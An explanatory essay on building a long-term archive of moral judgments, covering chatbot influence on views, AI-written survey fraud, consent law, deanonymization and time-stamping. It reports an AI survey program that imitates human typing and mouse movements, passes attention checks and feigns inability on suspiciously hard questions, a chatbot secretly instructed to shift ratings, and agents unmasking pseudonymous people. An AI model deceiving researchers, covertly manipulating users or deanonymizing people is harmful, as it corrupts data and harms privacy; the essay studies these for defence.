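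The evidence from real users comes from a year of logs from a website that gave access to ChatGPT, with 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users. The researchers extracted the concepts users mentioned, selected those about morality, politics or religion, and measured their variety by how closely related they were. Variety fell over the year in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

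Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, because other things may have changed around the same dates. They also measured the range of concepts users mention, which could narrow without the convergence of opinion they fear. A thousand people could all ask about abortion without agreeing on it. Archivists could ask the same questions every few years and check whether the spread of verdicts shrinks faster among heavy chatbot users.

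### Answers that AI wrote

Any such comparison needs answers that came from people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that fills in surveys with OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. The program gives each invented respondent an age, education, income and party, and keeps a record of their earlier answers. It can also imitate mouse movements, reading times and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. When a question was suspiciously hard, such as a request to write computer code, the program nearly always responded that it didn't know how.

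Completing a survey cost about five cents, while a typical one pays $1.50, so fraud could be very profitable. Westwood calculated that only 10 to 52 fake respondents could have reversed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 people, and the race was close. An archive is most vulnerable where its samples are small. If 20 of the 400 people representing a minority tradition were fakes who all gave the same answer, an evenly split tradition would appear to favor that answer by 52.5% to 47.5%.

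The program also refused to endorse two statements on a scale that measures the wish to see society fall into chaos, probably because of the model's safety training. Westwood could fix this by editing the instructions, but a fraudster might not make the effort. Fake answers could therefore make the public look more decent than it is and hide the repugnant views that an archive should preserve.

#### How common are they?

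In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood conflated three things: a person getting help from a chatbot, a program completing a survey after someone gives it the link, and a program operating in a survey company's panel without human help. They say he showed only that a program can complete a survey, and that to join a good panel and stay there, it would also need a credible history and have to pass checks on its identity, device and behaviour over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, the recruitment company, and another used to advise it.

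The distinction is good, but the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Westwood did not say that fakes dominate online panels, and he expected surveys that recruit by postal address to be largely safe. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that he withheld his code. He published the code that generates the answers but not the code that submits them. Withholding that part seems reasonable, though it makes the full system harder to test.

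In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms and tried to count how many were AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, but about 16% of another 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. The flagged answers were poor, more like the work of old scripted bots than of modern chatbots.

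Prolific built the detector and paid for the study. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the results, because outside researchers have no access to the tool. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. A detector that misses 2.4% of AI surveys would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 125. The trial used well-known assistants and a program of Prolific's own, so it gives little evidence of how well the detector would catch a program designed to evade it.

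*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests meant to expose AI, compared with 2.4% of people whom the researchers tested in person. Some who failed may have been careless people, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room. The two counts differ on the total, but both vary greatly by platform. People can also produce bad data without using AI. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes an estimate that 5–10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform. Better evidence may soon come from Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), who in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* have registered a trial with about 3,000 people that compares ways of detecting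 AI use.

#### How they differ from people's answers

People who get help from chatbots are a separate and probably larger group. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about privacy and drones in summer 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI help if a respondent copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every open question, or admitted using AI. On the same short survey, these criteria flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

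| | Suspected AI answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 31 words | 12 words |
| Median number of themes | 4 | 1 |
| Average similarity to others in the group (1 = same meaning) | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Wanted drone operators to delete their data | 11.1% | 29.6% |

The groups also differed in whom they said they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people under suspicion, 16 chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one person who was not under suspicion chose a scientist, and people in that group were more likely to name a relative or a performer.

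Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. Based on their percentages, about 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from MTurk, while nearly everyone in the comparison group came from Prolific, so some of these differences may be due to the platform rather than AI use. The differences in length and similarity do fit what other researchers have found about chatbots' writing, though.

Suppose that AI writes 2% of an archive's answers in 2026 and 20% in 2036. Rationales would become longer, cover more considerations and resemble one another more. A historian could easily conclude that the public had grown more thoughtful and that its values had become fixed, when the only change was that AI had written more of the answers.

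### A procedure for collecting answers

No single measure deals with both kinds of influence, but the following steps would catch a good deal of each.

1. **Interview a core sample in person.** Draw it at random from addresses, as Westwood recommends for research that needs high assurance. A thousand people would give a margin of error of about 3 points. Respondents can explain their reasons aloud and enter sensitive verdicts privately on a tablet with no internet connection. This keeps AI out of the answer, though it can't undo what a chatbot told the person last month.
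2. **Give some of the same sample the questions online.** If builders choose these people at random, a gap between their answers and the core sample's is a warning of AI-written text. Some of the gap may come from answering at home instead of in front of an interviewer, which the private tablet should reduce.
3. **Record how people produce online answers.** Pasting and typing patterns are more informative than the finished text, and respondents should know that the archive is keeping them. Blocking paste is a poor substitute. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29.4% of responses were nearly worthless, and they suspected that at least 27.5% of participants had still used AI.
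4. **Flag suspicious answers instead of deleting them.** Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 10,000 answers and a detector wrongly flags 2.4% of people. Even if it caught all 100, it would also flag about 238 real respondents. Deleting all of them would do more harm than good, particularly if the mistakes fall on people who write in a second language. Later researchers can run better detectors on the stored material.
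5. **Ask about AI use after the verdict.** Asking earlier may make people defensive or remind them of what a chatbot said.
6. **Interview people again, at least once under supervision.** Someone who pasted a rationale in March will probably struggle to explain it aloud in April. Poor recall is only a hint, since people also forget reasons of their own. The repeat also allows the interviewer to ask what has changed their mind since, and whether AI had any part in it.

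The AI questions should cover more than the nurse's record, which had only one line on AI, saying that she had never asked a chatbot about calves. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) includes a simple general question, "How often do you use artificial intelligence (AI) tools?" Using it would make the archive comparable with other surveys, and three more questions would also help.

| Question | What it adds | What it misses |
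|---|---|---|
| Have you discussed this subject with a chatbot? Which one, when, and what did it say? | Possible influence on this verdict | Forgotten chats, and chats about other moral questions |
| Did that change what you think? | The person's own account | Influence they did not notice |
| Did you use AI for any part of this answer, even the spelling? | Help with the wording | People who deny it |

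Denial is a problem when asking people whether they used AI. None of the 150 Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's study admitted using it, although the researchers suspected five of them and had told everyone that the answer would not affect their pay. The chatbot's name and date are also worth asking for, because developers keep changing how these systems behave. *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that even making an assistant more soothing could mute some communities' anger about injustice more than others'. Testing that conjecture later would require knowing who had used which system.

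### Why people who avoid AI are not a clean control group

A difference in moral views between heavy chatbot users and people who never use one may not be caused by AI, because people choose whether to use it. Those who abstain may be older, poorer, more religious or more suspicious of technology companies, and any of these could be associated with different moral views. Some avoid AI because they think it is morally wrong.

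Respondents are also exposed to AI indirectly. They read web pages and hear sermons written with its help, and they argue with friends who have consulted chatbots. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI text by August 2026, which suggests that exposure is hard to avoid. If AI has shifted everyone's views a little, comparing users with non-users will understate its influence. Text from before the 2022 cutoff is free of chatbot influence, but it was written by other people who weren't answering a particular question.

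Comparing how chatbot users' and non-users' answers change over time is more informative than comparing their answers at a single point. For example, between 2026 and 2030, the share who condemn early separation of calves might rise from 40% to 55% among people who take up chatbots, and from 35% to 45% among people who do not. The extra rise of 5 points estimates the chatbots' effect only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful, since people who take up new technology may also take up new moral views sooner.

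A better test would be an experiment. Builders could recruit 1,000 people who seldom use AI, record their views, and ask a random half to discuss the calf question with an ordinary chatbot that has no instructions to persuade. This would test whether such a chatbot changes people's views, which the experiments with Teng and colleagues' persuasive chatbot left open. The margin of error on a difference between two groups of 500 is about 6 percentage points when opinion is evenly split, so builders would need to ask several questions or measure each person's change in rating to detect a small effect. They should keep these participants out of the main sample, because otherwise the archive would be changing the views it is meant to record.

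### Is a view formed with AI help still the person's own?

People form most of their moral views with help. The nurse got hers from her mother, a ward sister or a book, but few people would say they belong to someone else. If the man in Leeds understood and accepted a good argument from a chatbot, it is hard to see why the source alone should make his conclusion less his own.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the autocomplete study, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that at least the "seed" is his. An archive should likewise take people's verdicts before showing them any AI-generated material. But requiring a view to start with the person is too strict a test of whether it is their own, because people's first thoughts often come from advertising or prejudice, and giving up a first view may lead them to one they hold more fully.

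Secret AI influence is more troubling than AI help. The participants in Hong Kong did not know that the chatbot had been instructed to change their ratings, and they might have resented it. Even if a new rating lasts, it may not be the participant's own, because the effects of manipulation can last too. A better test is whether participants would keep the view after learning how they came to hold it and hearing the best case against it. The archive's second interview could include this test for anyone who reports that a chatbot changed their mind.

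Telling people about the biased autocomplete afterwards did not undo its effect, so someone who still endorses a view after learning how AI influenced it may do so because the influence persists. It is still worth asking, since a person who drops the view on learning its history has given good evidence that it was not settled. An archive should keep the view either way, because it is what the person thought in 2026, and record its history beside it.

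If a thousand people reach the same verdict after consulting the same chatbot, each may hold it sincerely and for reasons they understand, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments would be. The same is true of a thousand readers of one newspaper. This is a reason to record which chatbot people used, regardless of whether the verdicts count as their own.

An AI-written answer counts as the respondent's judgment only if they have read it and accept it. An interviewer can check this by asking them to state their verdict and main reason aloud. People with dyslexia or those writing in a third language may use a chatbot to say exactly what they mean, and banning all AI help would exclude some of them. The archive can instead keep the respondent's verdict, mark the wording as AI-assisted, and store the spoken explanation as the rationale.

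## Obtaining consent for uses not yet known

An archive must ask the nurse's permission before it can keep her answer about calves. The interviewer can tell her that historians will read it, but nobody knows what an AI system will do with it in 2050. A system might build a simulated version of her and question it, or find early signs of dementia in her wording. People who posted on web forums in 2010 were in much the same position, since few could have guessed that companies would train chatbots on their posts.

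### What participants accept

Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for medical research, have the same problem because they collect samples long before anyone plans the studies. They have tried several kinds of consent, which *Public Attitudes toward Biobanking of Human Biological Material for Research Purposes* defines.

| Kind of consent | What the nurse would agree to | Weakness for an archive |
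|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study with a known purpose, such as a 2027 comparison of views on farming | Rules out every study that nobody has planned |
| Broad | Future studies within stated limits | She has to trust somebody else to apply the limits |
| Dynamic | Each new kind of use, as it comes up, through a website or app | She has to be alive, reachable and willing to reply |
| Tiered | The categories of use that she ticks | Builders have to guess the categories |

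Surveys differ on which kind of consent people prefer. In a Swiss survey of 5,086 people, 39% wanted a biobank to ask them about each new project, 29% said it would depend on the project and 18% wanted a single request, according to *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*. *Public awareness of and attitudes towards research biobanks in Latvia* also reports that most respondents preferred narrow consent, although Latvian biobanks use broad consent.

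*Lessons from HeLa Cells* describes an Iowa study in which 41% of 751 people surveyed by telephone chose broad consent, more than any other option. The respondents were mostly white, female and well educated. The questions were about leftover hospital samples that would otherwise be thrown away, which may have made people more relaxed about consent.

The most useful results come from people who have taken part in research. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes one study in which 60% of 279 participants wanted some limit on their consent, but only 30% wanted to hear about every new use. In another, 86% were content to let ethics committees decide how researchers used their blood. Many people apparently want limits but don't want to apply them themselves.

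It is unclear how far this carries over to moral judgments. Someone who would let cancer researchers reuse their blood may not want an AI company to reuse their views on abortion. Builders could test this by giving random halves of a pilot sample different consent forms and comparing who agrees to each. The result would matter for sampling as well as ethics, because people who refuse may hold different moral views from those who accept.

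Dynamic consent respects people's choices best, but it works poorly for an archive because contributors may die or become hard to reach. The nurse, if she is still alive, will be 91 in 2050. Even if everyone were easy to reach and 80% replied to each request, an archive that treated silence as refusal could use about a third of its records after five requests. The people who replied would also tend to be those comfortable with websites. The best arrangement is probably broad consent with a few tiers, plus a right for contributors to be told about new uses if they want.

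### What European law requires

Article 9 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or details of someone's sex life, unless an exception applies. One opinion about dairy farming may not amount to a philosophical belief, but the protection also covers data from which somebody could deduce a belief, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The board issues guidance on how to apply the GDPR, and it adopted these guidelines in April as a draft for consultation. An archive should treat every record as specially protected, since its staff could hardly separate the philosophical answers from the rest.

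One exception is explicit consent. Another covers research or archiving in the public interest, but only on the basis of EU or national law. The second exception would be more durable for an archive, because the archive's right to keep the nurse's answer would not depend on her continuing to agree. But a private group cannot declare itself a public-interest archive, and would have to find a law that covers its work.

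Broad consent can count as explicit consent if the builders define its limits. The EDPB accepts a field such as "sociological research in the field of criminology" as a sufficient description, but not "scientific research". By that standard, "research on how moral judgments change" is probably narrow enough and "anything that benefits humanity" is not. The form must also separate agreement to the interview from agreement to the data processing. Consent may not be freely given if the fee is a large part of someone's regular income.

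The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on the guidelines, gives the example of a hospital network that limits the validity of broad consent to five years. According to the full guidelines, the hospitals then stop adding new data about a patient unless the patient agrees again, but researchers can use the existing data for a longer period that the hospitals specify. An archive meant for use in 2050 could not work if consent to all use ended after five years, but it could adopt the hospitals' arrangement by asking for consent again before each new round of interviews and stating how long it will store the answers it already has.

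#### Deletion and correction

Under Article 17 of the European Union's regulation, the nurse can withdraw her consent and have her record deleted if the archive has no other legal ground for keeping it. The archive may refuse if deletion would make its research or archiving impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB interprets this exception narrowly. Deleting one record out of thousands will rarely ruin a study, but a refusal is easier to justify when there are few participants or when researchers are still tracking a trend.

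So the nurse could probably leave a sample of 10,000, while one of a dozen people who explained a minority tradition might not be able to, even though that person is much easier to identify. An archive should promise deletion to both of them, whatever the law lets it refuse. It will occasionally lose an important record, but people will speak more freely if they know they can leave. (Deleting a record without spoiling the proof of date for the others is a technical problem with known solutions.)

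Article 89 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires safeguards for research and archiving. Organisations must use no more personal data than they need, and only data that cannot identify anyone if that would serve the purpose. Article 89 also lets national law limit several rights, including the right to correct data. An unlimited right to correct data would be awkward for the archive, because a participant embarrassed by an old view might ask to replace it. The archive should instead store her new view as a separate dated answer, as it does after a second interview.

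The GDPR protects only living people, although national law can also protect the dead, as the European Archives Group (2018) explains in its draft guidelines for archives. In a country without such a law, the consent form may be the only limit on how people use the nurse's answers after she dies.

#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The nurse lives in Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended that version to expressly allow people to consent to an area of scientific research when researchers cannot yet say exactly what they will study.

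The EU has changed less so far. According to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extends the legal basis for processing specially protected data, but it amends the AI Act, not the GDPR. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that in November members of the European Parliament adopted a change that excuses some companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping full records of their data processing. The change still imposes obligations for high-risk activities, which may well include storing thousands of people's moral beliefs.

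A larger reform, the Digital Omnibus, is still a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces that the member states agreed their position on 21 October. They decided to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) explains that they would also let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without consent, though people could object. Negotiations can begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl expects in February.

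If that provision becomes law, a company might copy an archive's public files and claim a legitimate interest in training on them. A participant's "no" to AI training would then give little protection to text that anyone can download. Builders should therefore exclude from the public files any reasons written by participants who said no.

### Why reasons identify people

Removing the nurse's name does not make her anonymous. Very roughly, Leeds has 4,000 women aged 67, and perhaps 130 of them are retired nurses. If she mentions that she once worked in Zambia, only two or three women may fit the description. A verdict on a scale doesn't reveal such details, but people explain their moral views through their own lives, so the best rationales are often the easiest to trace to a particular person.

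Until recently, finding someone this way took an investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could do it. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real names on LinkedIn. They had a language model remove names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, and an agent with web access then tried to identify each person. It correctly named 226 (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

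These users had not hidden who they were, so they were probably easier to identify than most people. A second test used material closer to what an archive would hold. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect the scientists. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those names to be correct, though they could not fully verify them. Scientists publish papers that an agent can search for. A retired nurse may have left few traces online, but the archive has to protect her until 2050 against systems much better than these.

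At the same prices, trying to identify everyone in an archive of 10,000 people would cost between $10,000 and $40,000. Misidentifying people is also a danger, because readers could blame a stranger for someone else's racist answer.

Builders can make people harder to identify by removing detail, but this also removes meaning. For example, if the nurse had given a longer reason for worrying about infection, shortening it could help hide the nurse's identity but lose part of the reasoning.

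| Version of her reason | What it gives away | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| "We lost eleven babies on my ward in Lusaka in 1987, so I know what infection does." | Her work, a place, a year and an event | Nothing |
| "I have seen infection kill newborns, so I know what it does." | That she probably worked in health care | The scale of what she saw, and when and where |
| "Concerned about infection." | Almost nothing | That she was arguing from experience |

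The middle version seems right for a public file. The last would hide why her belief about infection was so firm, which is what a reader in 2050 would want to know.

Writing style can identify people even when the text contains no personal facts. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that identifies who wrote news articles, partly by measuring their style. Rewriting the articles with guidance from the agent's reasoning made the writers harder to identify while preserving the meaning. But a rewrite by an AI system adds AI wording to an archive meant to exclude it, and may remove hesitation or anger. An archive could publish such versions if it labels them and keeps the original words and recordings in a secure facility for approved researchers.

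### When a community should decide

Data protection law gives rights to individuals, but some knowledge belongs to a group. If a Māori elder explains a restricted incantation, her consent alone doesn't settle whether the archive may publish it. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued in 2019, address this gap. They are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. An archive that follows them would agree with a community beforehand on what it will collect, who may see it and what the community gets in return.

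The Passamaquoddy people of Maine show how this can work long after the recording. The anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded their songs and stories on wax cylinders in 1890, when nobody could have asked the singers about putting them online. The Library of Congress, which holds the cylinders, has given the tribe digital copies and added the tribe's labels to its online catalogue, including one that marks recordings as not for sale. The Passamaquoddy also run a website where they decide what the public can hear and what is only for members. The labels have no legal force, so withholding a file protects it better than labelling it.

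Community control over access can conflict with the archive's aim of recording dissent. Leaders could block an interview with a young woman who thinks their teaching about marriage is wrong. It seems best to let the community decide about its restricted teachings, songs and ceremonies, and to let each person decide about their own opinions. If the young woman quotes a restricted text while criticising it, the archive can withhold the quotation and keep her argument. If rival bodies each claim to speak for the community, the archive should keep the disputed material closed until they agree.

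### Reusing public posts

Moral advice forums hold millions of dated verdicts with reasons, including those in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, but almost none of the writers agreed to have their posts archived. The case for using the posts anyway is fairly strong. Posts from before November 2022 predate ChatGPT, so no later collection could replace them. Most writers used pseudonyms and would be impossible to contact. Including only those who could be found and asked would skew the collection towards people who are careless about hiding their identity.

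European law also has an exception, in Article 9 of the GDPR, for data that people have "manifestly made public". The European Data Protection Board sets a high threshold for this and wants researchers to check that users actively chose to post publicly. In one of its examples, psychologists who use public social media profiles also replace names with codes, tell the users about the study through the platform and let them object.

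The case against starts with what the writers wanted. Someone who asks strangers whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding wants advice that week, not a permanent record of her question. Her pseudonym suggests that she was willing to make the story public but not her connection to it, and easy identification exposes that connection. Her sister made nothing public, and the EDPB says the exception does not cover sensitive details that someone posts about a friend or relative. Bioethicists at the University of Toulouse, commenting on the draft, thought that uses of this exception should be rare and justified.

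On balance, an archive should keep old forum posts but should not publish them. Approved researchers could study the full text, and the public could see counts of verdicts and categories of reasons. The archive should announce the collection on the forum, delete posts when their authors ask, and leave out posts that their authors had removed before it collected them. It should not offer the collection for AI training, even if companies have already trained on the same posts, because nobody asked the writers for permission.

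### A model consent form

People who agree to an interview can make choices that forum users never had. These choices should be worded as plainly as those in the Australian survey that *Public trust and global biobank networks* describes, where one option read "I would like to be asked permission before each new study".

The embargo is the period during which the public cannot read the full answers, and its length is partly a guess about how long those answers could hurt someone. Britain keeps individual census returns closed for 100 years. That would be too long as a default here, because outsiders could not check researchers' claims about 2026 until 2126, but a participant with an opinion that is dangerous to hold may want an embargo that long. Approved researchers should have access immediately, or nobody could use the archive to detect AI influence in the 2030s.

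A committee will have to judge uses that nobody has thought of yet. The EDPB suggests including a representative of the participants, experts in the field and experts in data protection. Since the members in 2050 may have quite different values from the people who signed, they should be able to narrow a participant's permissions but never widen them. In the form below, a blank box means "no", and a person who refuses every optional use can still take part.

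| Item | What the participant reads | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | We keep your answers so that researchers can study how moral views change. We do not know everything that people or AI systems will be able to do with them. | Agree to the interview; agree separately to storage and research |
| Being identified | We remove your name, but someone may still work out who you are from what you say. | Publish my verdicts only; also publish an edited version of my reasons |
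| Embargo | Approved researchers can read your full answers now, under a contract that forbids them to identify you. The public cannot read them until the date you choose. | 25 years; 50 years; 100 years; never |
| AI analysis | Researchers may use AI systems to search and compare answers inside our secure facility. | Yes; no |
| AI training | Developers may train AI systems on your answers. We cannot take your answers back out of a system after training. | No; non-commercial research only; any developer |
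| Simulation | Someone may build an AI system that answers questions as if it were you. | Yes; no |
| Withdrawal | You can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. We will delete your answers and tell everyone to whom we gave a copy. We cannot undo finished research. | No choice needed |
| Changing your mind | If your views change, we will add a new dated answer and keep the old one. | Invite me again; do not contact me |
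| After your death | Your choices on this form still apply. You may name one person who can withdraw your answers but cannot change them. | Name a person; nobody; delete my answers when you learn of my death |
| New uses | A committee that includes participants decides whether a new use fits the purpose above. It cannot overrule a "no" on this form. | Let the committee decide; ask me first |
| No reply | If you chose "ask me first" and we cannot reach you within 60 days, we follow your choice here. | Let the committee decide; treat it as "no" |
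| Community knowledge | If you share a teaching that your community restricts, the community decides who may see or hear that part. | Name the body we should ask |
| Closure | Another organisation can take over your answers only if it accepts every promise on this form. Otherwise we will delete them. | No choice needed |

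## Proving dates and keeping the files usable

An archive may change hands several times before 2050, and a reader then will want some assurance that nobody rewrote the nurse's answer. Altering a paper notebook usually leaves signs in the ink or the binding, but someone can alter a digital file, including the date stored in it, without leaving a trace.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) began by considering a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. Such a service could read private documents, lose them, or help a dishonest customer by entering a false date. They solved the first two problems by having customers send only a hash of each document.

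### Hashes and hash trees

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, because changing one letter changes the whole fingerprint. With a sound method, nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. A service can therefore date the hash without seeing the document, and the owner can later produce the document to show it matches.

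Haber and Stornetta addressed the problem of false dates by linking the certificates, so that each one includes details of the request before it. To back-date a record to March, the service would have to insert it into a chain whose later links other customers already hold. A company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and was still printing its current hash in the New York Times in 2018, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020).

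Checking a long chain link by link is slow. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced it with a hash tree. With four records, A to D, of which A is the nurse's, the tree works like this:

1. Hash each record to get a, b, c and d.
2. Join a to b and hash the result to get ab. Do the same with c and d to get cd.
3. Join ab to cd and hash the result to get the root.
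4. Publish the root.

To prove that the nurse's record was in the tree, the archive gives a reader the record and two hashes, b and cd. The reader hashes the record to get a, combines a with b to get ab, and combines ab with cd. If the result matches the published root, the record is unchanged. If someone had altered "not wrong" to "wrong", a would be different, and so would everything computed from it. The reader learns nothing about what the other three people said.

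Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to each proof:

hashes needed = log₂(number of records), rounded up

Each proof needs 14 hashes in an archive of 10,000 records and 20 hashes (640 bytes) in an archive of a million. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm and a forger would have to alter every copy.

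### What a stamp proves

A time stamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but like the date of a web snapshot, it does not show when someone wrote the contents. Haber and Stornetta recommend treating a time stamp only as evidence that nobody back-dated the document.

To prove that a file was made after a certain date, the archive must also include something in it that nobody could have known before then. An interviewer could begin each recording by reading out the root published that morning, and the archive could stamp the recording that evening. This would prove that the file was made between those two times. But an AI system could generate a fake interview that includes the root that same afternoon. The stamp cannot prove that a human gave the answer, or that the person was sincere, so the archive still needs supervised interviews and second sessions.

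A stamp also cannot show that the collection is complete. Staff could drop the racist answers before computing the first hash. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company stamp a daily log of its documents, which would expose any that it later destroyed. An archive could also stamp the list of invited people before fieldwork begins, so that readers can check that every invitation led to a recorded answer, refusal or withdrawal. Dishonest staff might still stamp two versions of a day's interviews and later produce whichever suited them. The archive can make that much harder by announcing in advance the one place where it will publish each day's root.

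### Material that nobody stamped in time

Most forum posts and web pages from before 2022 have no stamp from that period. Stamping a collection of 2019 posts now proves only that the posts existed by December 2026, when AI could already have written them. A library's dated record of receiving the collection would be better evidence. So would copies that several institutions obtained separately before 2022, because a forger would have had to change every copy.

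Edwards (2020), in *Fake video threatens to rewrite history. Here’s how to protect it*, expects historians to authenticate digital material much as they do now, by tracing where it first appeared and comparing versions. In Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI*, a Stanford group describes linking a news photograph from Panama to the photographer's contact sheet, spoken testimony and press credentials. Someone could fake each of these, but making them all agree would take more work.

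Edwards also proposed a "cryptographic ark", a digitised collection of the twentieth century's films, books, music and other media, stamped on a date such as 1 January 2022. People a century later could check that a recording existed before convincing fakes were easy to make. ChatGPT appeared eleven months after that date, so an ark stamped now would be weaker evidence that its texts are genuine.

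*Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a forger has to finish a fake before the stamp's date, using the tools available then, while methods for detecting fakes can keep improving. Commenters replied that the Internet Archive already dates its copies, and that it would be very surprising if it back-dated any. The post's author answered that a hacker, a government or an employee with a motive might change the dates. The commenters' objection seems fairly strong for public web pages, because copies often exist in several places. It is much weaker for a moral archive, because outsiders cannot see its fullest records and may have no other copy to compare them with.

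### Stamping services and public ledgers

A trusted service can time-stamp an archive's roots under *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001), or the archive can enter them in a public ledger such as a blockchain.

| | Trusted service | Public ledger |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | The service adds the time to a hash and signs both | Many computers hold copies of a growing list of entries, and the archive adds its root |
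| What a reader has to trust | The service's honesty, and the secrecy of its signing key | That nobody controls enough of the network to rewrite old entries |
| Precision | Usually a second or better | Often minutes or hours |
| How it fails | A thief with the key issues back-dated stamps | People abandon the ledger and keep no copies |

The ledger's lack of precision hardly matters here, since few readers will care about the hour of the interview. Its independence from any one company is an advantage, but no one can promise that a particular ledger will have users in 2050. Using both takes little storage. By the forum post's estimate, stamps for the Internet Archive's 780 billion items would take up about 50 terabytes. By the same method, stamps for 10,000 records would fit in less than a megabyte.

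Starling Lab's *Timestamp Verification* lists several ledgers and stamping services the lab worked with between 2020 and 2024. A new non-profit in Munich plans to combine ledgers with signatures from the institutions that hold the files, and is preparing a pilot with three to five such institutions, according to *Digital historical evidence will become unverifiable unless*. A signature would show who vouched for the file, which a ledger entry does not. An archive could also send each root to a dozen libraries and ask them to sign and date it. Haber and Stornetta note in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that security depends on certain hashes remaining available, so it helps to keep the roots in many places.

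### Renewing stamps before they fail

Haber and Stornetta observe that breaking a hash method casts doubt on every time stamp made with it, whereas past bank transfers remain valid even if someone breaks the method that protects them. Their example of a reasonably secure hash method was MD4, designed by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest. By 1996 another cryptographer had found two different files with the same MD4 hash.

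The remedy is to stamp the records again with a better method while the old one is still sound. The new stamp has to cover both the record and its old certificate, because the certificate contains only the old hash. If a forger later finds a second record with that hash, the certificate fits both, and a new stamp on the certificate alone does not show which is genuine. Haber and Stornetta at first thought stamping the certificate was enough, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this. IETF's *RFC 4998*, an internet standard that Gondrom and colleagues wrote in 2007, uses the corrected method.

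A forger also needs a second record that makes sense, and random characters in the middle of the nurse's answer would look suspicious. Fixed fields and plain text therefore give some extra protection. Audio files give less, because a forger can hide meaningless data in them.

Cryptographic methods can become outdated with little notice, as two announcements on the same day in early December 2026 illustrated. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, assessed new research by Anthropic and remained confident in its standards for resisting quantum computers, but urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a separate discovery that affects algorithms "currently in use". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's technology chief called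 the discovery valid and saw no immediate threat, but declined to name the algorithms.

An archive therefore cannot count on a public warning before its method fails. It should renew on a fixed schedule, perhaps every five years, and sooner after a relevant warning. It should also compute two hashes of every record from the start, using methods of different design, so that a forger would have to defeat both. The signatures of stamping services need the same attention, though a root printed in a newspaper doesn't depend on a signature. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how NIST intends to replace signature methods that quantum computers could break.

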